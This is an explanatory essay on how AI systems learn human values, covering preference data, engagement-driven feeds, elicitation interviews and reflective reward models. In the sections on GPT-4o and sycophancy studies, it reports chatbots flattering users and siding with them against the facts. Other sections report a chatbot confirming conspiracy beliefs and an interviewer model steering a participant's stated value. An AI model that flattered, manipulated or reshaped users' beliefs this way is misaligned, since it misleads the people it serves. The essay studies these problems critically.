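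*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how trouble can help an observer who can't learn any more by watching someone's choices. Suppose Marta's favourite café serves a good meal half the time. If she remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half the bad ones as good, the café seems good to her 75% of the time. A diner with an accurate memory would make the same choices in a town where that café really was good 75% of the time and the other cafés were correspondingly better. An observer who sees only where the diners eat can't tell them apart, however long he watches.

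Suppose Marta's bias is confirmation bias, so that the surer she is of the café, the more readily she explains away a bad meal. The observer could arrange a run of bad meals. An accurate diner would give up on the café, while a biased diner who was confident enough at the start would probably keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run can make the observer's error as small as he likes, provided the diner is confident enough to begin with. The test can fail for a fixed bias. For example, if Marta sometimes forgot good meals but never mistook a bad one, she would react to the bad run as the accurate diner would. The proof also assumes a particular way of choosing between cafés, and it leaves open whether patient watching alone might reveal confirmation bias.

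The bad meals challenge Marta's liking for the café, but the observer uses them only to find out whether she sees the café accurately. Her values could be the same before and after.

### The reasons behind a ranking

Besides objecting to the models of human error, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of the work on aligning AI (making AI systems act as people intend) wrongly treats preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so someone who knows only the preferences cannot tell how they will carry over to something new.

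Suppose Marta has given up beef to spare animals, and her neighbour has given it up to protect his heart. Both now always choose mushroom pie over beef stew. Then a shop starts selling beef grown from cells, which has the same fat but involves no slaughter. Marta may well buy it, but her neighbour should not. A reward model fitted to their earlier dinners would have scored the two dishes the same way for both of them.

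Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as kindness and cost, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. The second stage may fail. In their example, someone must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a secure country with no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A single score for each option cannot express that, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Adding up scores moment by moment also makes it hard to represent wishes that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise.

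The proposal describes how Marta thinks more faithfully than a single score does, but it is harder to fit because it has more hidden parts to infer from the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may provide too little information about a person's values. They hope that language models can supply some of the missing information, since these models have learned how people use words like "helpful" and "honest".

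People can mean different things when they name the same value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people meant that the model should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and others that it should report unpopular views. A single weight on "honesty" would not separate these meanings. Respondents also often distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot show. These were quick answers of about 40 words, so they are stated preferences and probably not reflective ones.

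In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 87% relied on maximising some measure of utility. By their count, 53% treated values as unchanging and only 9% based values on principles.

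The figures are rough. Smart and colleagues built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so it was bound to contain a lot of preference data. Two readers also gave the same answer only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and 51% of the time on whether it treated them as fixed. The broad finding probably still holds, since 79% is a large majority, but it describes one influential tradition better than the whole field.

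A paper can also leave "values" undefined without confusing anyone, if it claims little. Smart and colleagues themselves quote the InstructGPT paper, which says the training matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'". The problem arises when somebody markets a model trained on those preferences as aligned with human values.

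### The case for comparisons

There is still a good case for preference data, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of it. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check their homework, they usually know how to trade price against quality or speed against comfort, and a score can capture those trade-offs well enough. People who rate a chatbot's answers often have a similarly limited task, such as judging how well an answer follows an instruction. Their ratings were never meant to reveal what makes a life good, though some critics complain that they don't.

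Those ratings may also involve more judgment than the word "preference" suggests. If the company tells Marta to click on the more accurate answer, and she checks a date before clicking, she has appraised the answer in roughly Dewey's sense. Her reasons aren't recorded, but they influenced which answer she chose.

Another advantage of comparisons is that people don't have to explain their choices, which avoids the problems that giving reasons caused in the jam and clipboard experiments. People can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to say what makes it better. Similarly, a record of what Huck did on the river would have shown that he valued Jim, even though he could not have told an interviewer so.

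Asking people for their reasons may not escape Armstrong and Mindermann's argument either. What Marta says in an interview is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth and understands her own reasons. Interviews may still be worth having, because those assumptions are often reasonable.

The company in the worked example went wrong because of which answers it showed Marta, and it corrected the mistake with more comparisons. The example is therefore a weaker objection to comparisons than it may seem. Anyone who collects preference data can look for features that tend to occur together and write answers that separate them, but it is hard to know which features to separate. The company thought of tone and honesty, but Marta may have been responding to length, or to a turn of phrase that reminded her of her mother, and the company would not think to test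 for either.

A defender also has to assume that Marta's click reflects what she would still approve of later. She spends perhaps a minute on each pair of answers and never finds out what happened to anyone who followed the advice. This hardly matters for a question about train times, but if the advice was about whether to leave a job, she may have chosen an answer that the reader later regretted following.

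## When quick approval and later judgment disagree

A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party may want the host to refill it, or may hope somebody takes it away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain how people can regret the time they spend on social media even though the companies constantly run experiments to find out what users want.

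One explanation is that the companies have other priorities. They earn most of their money from advertising, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) points out, so they gain when people stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues imagined a company that wants only to make its users happy, and showed that even this company can make users worse off if it assumes that they want whatever they keep consuming.

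### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Suppose Marta opens an app and scrolls through posts. In the model, two selves share control. Her deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and would like to see a few posts and then stop. Her impulsive self reacts only to the post in front of her. Each post has a probability *p* of triggering the impulsive self, which makes her go straight on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her deliberate self decides whether to continue.

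After each post there is a probability *q* that her deliberate self still wants more. Each post she wants is worth *v* to her on average. Every post, wanted or not, also costs her *W*, which is what she could have gained by doing something else. On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts, and then sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) only because they hook her. This gives:

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

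If *q* is 0.8, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, Marta wants five posts and gains 1 from each. The table shows two versions of what happens as the posts become more gripping. In one, their value *v* stays at 2. In the other, it rises with their grip and equals 2 + *p*.

| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Posts seen per visit | Benefit if gripping posts are no better | Benefit if gripping posts are also better |
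|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4, so she stays away | 0.5 |

If gripping posts are no better than others, raising *p* from 0 to 0.75 makes Marta see 60% more posts but get less than half as much benefit. At 0.9, visiting would leave her worse off, so her deliberate self stops opening the app. A company that measured only how long she stayed would see her use rise steadily until she suddenly quit. If gripping posts are also better, making them somewhat more gripping helps her, and the harm begins only at higher levels.

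The company can't tell from the length of her visits whether it is helping her. If it had instead improved the posts so that she wanted eight of them (*q* = 0.875) and none hooked her, she would still see eight posts, but her benefit would be 8 instead of 2.

The model shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, so any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra posts counts for nothing. At *p* = 0.75 Marta sees three posts she didn't want. If each gave her pleasure worth 1, and that pleasure counted, the posts would do her no harm. Watson could accept the assumption that only the deliberate self's preferences count more easily than Perry, who gives any liking some weight. But Berridge's work on wanting without liking suggests that posts could keep Marta scrolling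 without giving her much pleasure, so we would need to know how she felt at the time.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a real feed gave people what they said they wanted. Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, sharing or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person, so nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Both sets reflected whom the person had chosen to follow, so a difference between them would probably come from the ranking.

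Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they liked Twitter's selection very slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, Twitter's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24, and left people feeling worse about the other side.

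Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. Use and stated preference therefore conflicted for political tweets but barely agreed for tweets overall, so the study does not show that ranking by use fails people in general.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from what people had said. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest scorers out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

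The researchers had broken ties between equally rated tweets at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks on opponents became much rarer, and readers did not see more from their own side. The feed was just as good by the readers' own ratings, because the change affected only tweets they had rated the same. So readers had only tolerated much of the hostility in the third feed, though they had asked for some of it.

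Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. A platform could search for polite tweets from the other side, which readers might welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and nobody tracked them over time.

Northwestern University (2026) reports a more recent, two-month experiment in which its researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and one of their own design. Their feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive discussion more likely. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The new feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. If people had been engaging with toxic posts because they enjoyed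 them, their enjoyment should have fallen.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI scores its models' answers in training by several signals. According to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that people click after an answer. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

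OpenAI also had a warning before the release. Some of its expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, although the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it, but later called this the wrong decision. The tests a model had to pass before release did not include one for flattery.

This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The account also doesn't establish that users changed their minds, since those who liked the update in the trial may have kept liking it while other people complained. The clearest disagreement was between users' first reactions and the judgment of OpenAI's staff.

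### People prefer the chatbot that agrees with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people. They first gave 11 language models requests for personal advice. The models approved of what the person had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

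They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

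People who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In messages to the other person in a quarrel, 50% of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

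When people were told that a reply came from an AI system, they trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. So a low rating doesn't mean that a reply had no effect on someone's judgment.

A company that trained its model on ratings like these would probably get a more agreeable model. That seems well established, but it is less certain that the agreeable model in the experiments gave people worse advice. The experiments compared a flattering model with a critical one and had no neutral model, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves too much. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and some participants may have owed no apology. Cheng and colleagues also did not ask people weeks later what they thought of the advice, so the experiments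 compared people's quick approval with the researchers' view of a good outcome.

### Conversations that people later regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect people's privacy, a language model read and classified the conversations.

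The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Like Schwartz, they understand values as guiding principles that hold across situations. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They counted conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, in which a user handed over a moral judgment, and in which a user handed over a decision that depended on her values. Some users, for instance, asked at every step what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word.

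Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds.

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. Quick ratings may be a poor guide to what is good for people, or people may have a lasting wish for someone else to decide. Marta might value not having to agonise over every message, as she might value having a good accountant. Deferring to someone can be a considered choice, and the researchers do not count it as harmful in itself.

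They also found people who had acted on what the chatbot told them. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted and often regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe in conspiracies or similar fantasies after the chatbot confirmed their suspicions. Some cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships. Most of this group expressed no regret and went on believing.

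A company that waited for people to complain would learn about the messages but miss most of the false beliefs. The longer a distorted belief lasts, the more it distorts the person's opinion of the conversation that produced it, so later approval can be as misleading as a quick thumbs-up.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues proposed a way to collect better ratings. Before a person rates an answer, she sees a simulation of what might happen to someone who followed it. Suppose Marta asks a shop's chatbot whether an oven has a grill, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. She would probably rate the answer highly on the spot, but poorly after the simulation showed the oven arriving without one.

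Liang and colleagues tested the method in simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people. Models trained on the later ratings served people better than models trained on immediate ones, and people remained highly satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that one simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

The method resembles Dewey's view that a value judgment is a prediction that experience can refute. It works best when Marta lacks a fact but her wants stay the same, as with the grill. If she asks whether to leave her job, the simulation has to guess how her new colleagues will treat her and what she will care about a year from now. Her rating would then depend on how good those guesses are.

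### What a change of mind can show

Suppose a chatbot writes a sharp message for Marta to send to her sister. Marta likes it and sends it, but a week later she says she wishes she hadn't. Her later opinion may reflect her real value, but there are several other explanations.

She may be judging the message by how things turned out. Many of the people who told Claude that a message "wasn't me" had just been rejected or blocked. If the same borrowed words had led to a date, some of them might never have complained. Good advice can still turn out badly, so a method that shows people only one outcome will sometimes penalize good advice for bad luck. Showing several possible outcomes would reduce this problem.

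Marta may also be embarrassed, or want to seem kinder than she is. People in a survey may say they want serious news when they would be happier with gossip. The Twitter experiment offers some evidence against this explanation, because participants who wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have said no to attacks on their opponents, and participants often didn't. But people may think such attacks are respectable when they come from their own side.

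A person's state of mind also affects her answer. When calm, Marta might underrate how much standing up for herself mattered to her when she was angry. Later answers are also not always reflective. The Twitter users judged about twenty tweets in a single sitting, which gave them little time to consider reasons or consequences. Their answers were stated preferences, and the experiments on giving reasons suggest that more thought would not necessarily have made those answers better guides to enjoyment.

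These explanations predict different things, so researchers could test them against one another:

| Why Marta disapproves a week later | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| She has learned a relevant fact | People who learn the fact beforehand decide against sending the message |
| The message happened to turn out badly | People whose sisters took a similar message well have no regrets |
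| She wants to look good | She disapproves less when her answer is anonymous |
| Her mood has changed | She approves of the message again the next time she is angry |
| It went against something she values | She disapproves whatever her mood, her audience or the outcome, and writes her own messages from then on |

The explanations can be true together. When Marta learns that her sister was ill at the time, for example, she may discover that the message conflicts with one of her values. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same things more than once, starting before anyone knows the outcome. Neither Milli and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues did this.

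It would also help to watch how people control their own behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people add breaks to their feeds, whether they leave as soon as a break interrupts them, and whether they come back on other days. A company could also look at how people's satisfaction changes with the length of their visits. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the posts are probably both valuable and hard to stop reading. But a company should not aim only to minimise regret, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

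A fairer test of two feeds would give people a month with each, in random order, and then let them choose which to keep. Researchers could check a few months later whether they had switched back. If someone chose the calmer feed, kept it when switching was easy, and said in private that she preferred it, that would be good evidence that she valued it.

To study the flattering chatbots' effects, researchers could follow up with both people in a quarrel after a few months. If those who had talked to the agreeable version still thought they were right after hearing the other side properly, flattery might have done their judgment little harm. If they changed their minds once they understood what the other person had gone through, their quick approval had probably depended on not knowing this.

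Some likings that trouble other people would pass all these tests. A Twitter user might read attacks on the other party for a month, try a feed without them, think it over calmly and still want the attacks back. That would be good evidence that he valued the attacks, and anyone who wanted to remove them from his feed would have to justify this by the harm they do to others.

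## Finding out people's values by asking for reasons

Having Marta try each of two feeds for a month may show which one she would keep, but not why, and nobody can run such a trial for every question people ask a chatbot. Some researchers instead have a language model interview people about their reasons. The model supplies the challenge, much as the teacher did in values clarification. The researchers then turn the answers into a record that could guide an AI system.

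### From a slogan to a written value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a method called moral graph elicitation on 500 Americans, a sample that matched the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old leave his computer and do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them.

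The researchers follow Charles Taylor's account of strong evaluation and define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy expresses a value, because it is part of what she cherishes in the friendship, whereas being open just makes the dinner possible.

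By this definition, wanting ChatGPT to advise the girl against an abortion is a preference, and "pro-life" is a slogan. The value behind them might be helping her find people with more life experience who can give her perspective. Klingefjord and colleagues would also split a word like "honesty" into several values, depending on whether people attend to how strong the evidence is, how a listener might misunderstand, or whether the words feel true to them.

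However, the requirement that a value be "not merely instrumental" does not separate values from tastes, because Ruth doesn't eat ice cream as a means to anything. Only a further condition rules out her liking, which is that the criterion must concern something the person wants to uphold, honour or cherish. This condition is closer to Taylor's idea of a worthy desire, but the chatbot has to judge in each interview whether an answer meets it.

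People often began with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot could then ask what they had paid attention to in a similar choice, what good thing the rule protected, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. In the poster experiment, women instead had to say why they liked something. Asking people about an episode from their lives may be less likely to produce invented reasons, although they can misremember what they were paying attention to.

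When the chatbot had enough material, it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant could ask for changes. If an earlier participant's card seemed to express the same value, the software showed that card instead and asked how well it fitted. Some people therefore approved a card based on somebody else's interview. When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% said the shared card represented them well.

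The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants. This may be because nearly everyone had a value that bore on the question, or because the interviewer could not recognise when a person didn't have one. The figure alone is not enough to tell which.

### Judging whether a change is a gain in wisdom

GPT-4 then related the cards to one another. It picked pairs in which the second value might be a wiser version of the first, and for each pair wrote a story about someone who moved from the first to the second. In one story, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success and forced himself through routines. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, he found himself reading about it for hours without effort, and concluded that curiosity had been the better route to achievement.

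Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. The researchers used "wiser" to mean that the new value clarified what had mattered in the old one, or balanced it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that situation. Moving from discipline to curiosity could qualify because both aim at a sense of achievement. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family life would be a change of subject, and participants did not rank those two values.

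If most people who judged a move called it a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the situation, such as "when motivation is an issue". The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest value for a situation, they used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit if the arrows leading to it come from values that have a lot of credit themselves. Suppose three arrows lead to value A, and a single arrow leads from A to value D. Counting arrows would put A first, but PageRank, with its usual settings, puts D first because D receives most of A's credit.

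This lets a few people's insight build on the judgments of many. The researchers looked at 60 interviews with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Dewey would probably have welcomed a method that gave weight to people who had lived through the difficulty. But this is one value on one topic, and other participants may have favoured it for reasons unconnected with anyone's experience. The same feature makes mistakes more serious, since one persuasive story about moving from A to D could decide which value ranks first.

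The participants' arrows formed only one small loop, in which each value was supposedly wiser than the one before it. Klingefjord and colleagues count the scarcity of loops as evidence that people's judgments of wisdom are coherent. But GPT-4 had proposed the moves between values, and a model that ranks values consistently by wisdom would tend to propose moves that fit together. Some of the order may therefore have come from the model, although people could reject its proposals.

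The process took participants about 15 minutes, and 89.1% felt well represented by it. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. On every relevant survey question, the method scored higher than an alternative in which people propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals.

The researchers also showed people their own value in the finished graph beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere the paper reports that 89% endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, and the weaker one is safer, because a person can think her value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the one others judged wiser.

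Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. They tried out the cards by having one of the researchers talk with a version of GPT-4 that looked up suitable values during the conversation. The study therefore tested a way of collecting and ordering values, but not whether people would want a chatbot that followed them.

### A dialogue for each person

A moral graph combines many people's judgments, but Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, wanted a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a simple computer game in which a blue agent shared a grid of apples and garbage with three grey agents, each of which had its own orchard. Participants had to decide when the blue agent was behaving respectfully.

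Each participant first commented on a varied set of examples. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features she was using and suggested others she might consider. For instance, if she had said only that the agent should stay in its own orchard, the model might suggest that she also consider whether it picks up garbage. She explained why these features were or weren't important to her. If this changed her mind, she went back over the examples, as seven of the 21 participants did.

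After that, the system looked for a new example about which it was unsure. It estimated the probability that she would call the agent's behaviour respectful, and calculated

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1. The system showed her the highest-scoring example to judge and explain. The finished reward model was a language model that took the whole conversation as input and classified new examples on her behalf.

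Participants then labelled 50 examples, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 that the models had not seen. Each model was compared with a baseline that used examples chosen in the same way and the person's explanations, but no reflective dialogue. The reflective models scored 68% and the baseline 59%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident, and the reflective models scored 65% and the baseline 53%. The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The second is less certain, because with only nine people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

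People meant very different things by "respectful". The researchers found 12 features in the participants' explanations. One participant used a single feature, three used seven each, and only two relied on the same set. A conventional model trained on everyone's labels together did no better than guessing in the apple game, which supports using personal models.

Reflection wasn't always the most efficient way to learn what someone wanted. The driverless-car dialogues took about 18 minutes on average and reached 65%. Labelling 30 dilemmas would have taken about seven minutes at the speed people worked afterwards, and a small conventional model trained on 30 of one person's labels reached 79%. But that model had the advantage of 26 numbers describing each dilemma, so somebody had already decided which features might matter. A model that had to learn from pictures of the dilemmas reached only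 67%. In the apple game, the dialogue did better than 30 labels, which gave 59%. Asking for reasons seems to help most when people disagree about what a word means and nobody knows in advance which features they will use.

### Two wider proposals

Some researchers want to make this kind of questioning part of everyday technology. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that companies, markets, governments and the AI systems they use distort what people care about. For example, a wish for friendship becomes time spent on a platform, then advertising sales, then quarterly revenue. They propose "thick models of value", which record people's reasons and how their values fit together, and should make it possible to distinguish values from tastes, fads and addictions.

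If someone asked about healthy living, an assistant that worked this way might find out that she cared about having energy and enjoying exercise. It would not assume that she wanted to live as long as possible. The proposal also describes intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of customers, so that a gym would earn money when its members stayed fit rather than when they paid their fees.

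Edelman and colleagues describe such models as "still mostly theoretical". Their main example of one in use is moral graph elicitation, which three of them designed. The survey of 500 Americans supports only the part of the proposal about collecting values. They also draw on work in which artificial agents learn social norms from the behaviour of a group. The intermediaries and faster democratic institutions they hope for are still only ideas.

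Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from evidence that people construct preferences as they go along. They conclude that any attempt to find out what someone wants also influences what she wants. They argue that an AI system cannot avoid influencing people, so its designers should limit the influence. Two of their five proposed constraints bear directly on interviews. When the person looks back, she should still endorse what happened, and the system should not move her preferences too far or too fast.

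The second constraint compares people's preferences with and without the system. Suppose two similar groups rate how much animal suffering should affect what they eat, from 0 to 10. The group that has not been interviewed averages 4 in each of three weeks. The group that has talked to a chatbot averages 7, then 6, then 5. The gaps are 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6. Kanwal and Tran would set one limit on the gap at any time and another on the total. If the limits were 2 and 8, the chatbot would exceed the first limit in week one but stay within the second.

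The calculation treats all influence alike, so a chatbot that taught people something true about slaughterhouses could score the same as one that made them feel guilty. A separate constraint, that the system must not increase people's factual errors, partly solves this problem. Looking back can also fail, because a chatbot that changed what Marta cares about may have won her approval in the process. The two constraints therefore have to be used together. Kanwal and Tran complain that *Full-Stack Alignment* is largely descriptive, but their own paper presents a theoretical framework without an experiment, and it does not specify how to measure preferences, what to compare them with or where to set the limits.

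### The interviewer may produce the value

If a chatbot asks the questions, suggests the answers and writes the summary, the value it records may come partly from the chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues published a transcript that illustrates this problem. A participant said that ChatGPT should tell the girl not to have an abortion, because life is sacred to God. When asked for a personal experience, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion. She now thought she had not considered the full outcome then.

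The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to be faithful would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide interactions with all users. She still refused. It then asked if the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she answered, and it thanked her for submitting her value.

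But the interview had begun with a request for help deciding how ChatGPT should answer other people. The chatbot got her to agree by narrowing that question, and the card it had shown her left out her condition. Many readers will prefer the card's tolerance to what she said, but that does not make it her value. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success at finding the values behind ideology, but in this case it seems to have removed part of what the woman believed.

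The stories about wisdom raise the same worry, since GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Edelman and colleagues criticize methods that record values as ordinary text on similar grounds, because after a long dialogue it is hard to separate what a person would have said unprompted from what a model suggested and the person accepted. A values card has a stricter format, but that format doesn't show whether the content came from the person or the model.

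Blair and colleagues report that their system's suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. Some participants considered features they hadn't thought of before, while others kept their original view. The researchers regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But everyone labelled the test examples after the dialogue. If a suggestion about garbage changed what a participant meant by "respectful", a reward model given that suggestion would predict her later labels better, even if she would have labelled the examples differently before the dialogue. The nine-point gain could therefore come from understanding participants' views better, from changing those views, or both.

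### How to tell help from steering

Four tests would help to separate these possibilities. The two studies ran only some of them:

| Test | Result that would suggest steering | Moral graph study | Reflective dialogue study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again after some weeks | The value has faded | Not run | Not run |
| Use different interviewers | Each finds the values it favours | Not run; GPT-4 interviewed everyone | Not run; GPT-3.5 questioned everyone |
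| Ask people later about the process | They feel that it pushed them | Partly: surveys after taking part | Partly: a short interview in the same session |
| Predict choices in new conflicts | The recorded value predicts them poorly | Not run | Partly: 20 new examples, in the same session |

The moral graph study checked whether values applied to new topics. Participants judged cards from other people's interviews. They found a card wise for their chosen question about as often when it came from an interview on a different question (38.3%) as when it came from one on the same question (38.2%). This could mean that the values generalise well, or that many cards were too easy to agree with. The study tested what people say ChatGPT should attend to, without requiring them to give anything up.

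Each test in the table can mislead if a researcher runs it alone. A value can last even if somebody planted it, as the false answers in the Swedish experiments did for a week. Approval is weak evidence because people tend to rate a chatbot more highly when it agrees with them. Two interviewers may agree because they share a bias, which is likely if both are language models trained on similar text. It would be more informative to have Marta's nephew interview one group and a cattle farmer interview another. And if an interview has changed what someone wants, their choices in new conflicts will change too, so predicting those choices accurately doesn't show that the value was there before the interview.

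Researchers can deal with much of this by recording people's views before the interview and not interviewing some of them. In the apple game, everyone could label 20 examples at the start. The system would then hold the dialogue with three groups, suggesting garbage collection to the first, taking turns to the second and nothing to the third. A fourth group would have no dialogue. All four would label examples again that day and a month later. If the dialogue only helped people to express themselves, their labels would change little and the reward model would also predict the labels they gave at the start. If the first group began to favour agents that collected garbage and the second did not, the suggestions must have had an effect.

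The suggestions may still have helped, since a participant may have cared about garbage all along and not thought of it. To check, the researchers could tell everyone what they had suggested to the other groups, let them consider both features, and see whether their labels converged. If they did, the order of the suggestions probably had little effect on the final labels. If people stayed with whichever feature they had heard first, the interviewer had partly decided their labels for them.

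Researchers could check the stories in a similar way by having GPT-4 write an equally careful story about someone who moves from curiosity to discipline, perhaps a gifted student who starts ten projects and finishes none. If most readers of each story said that its narrator had become wiser, their answers would reflect the writing rather than the values. If most readers said so for only one of the stories, there would be more reason to trust the arrow.

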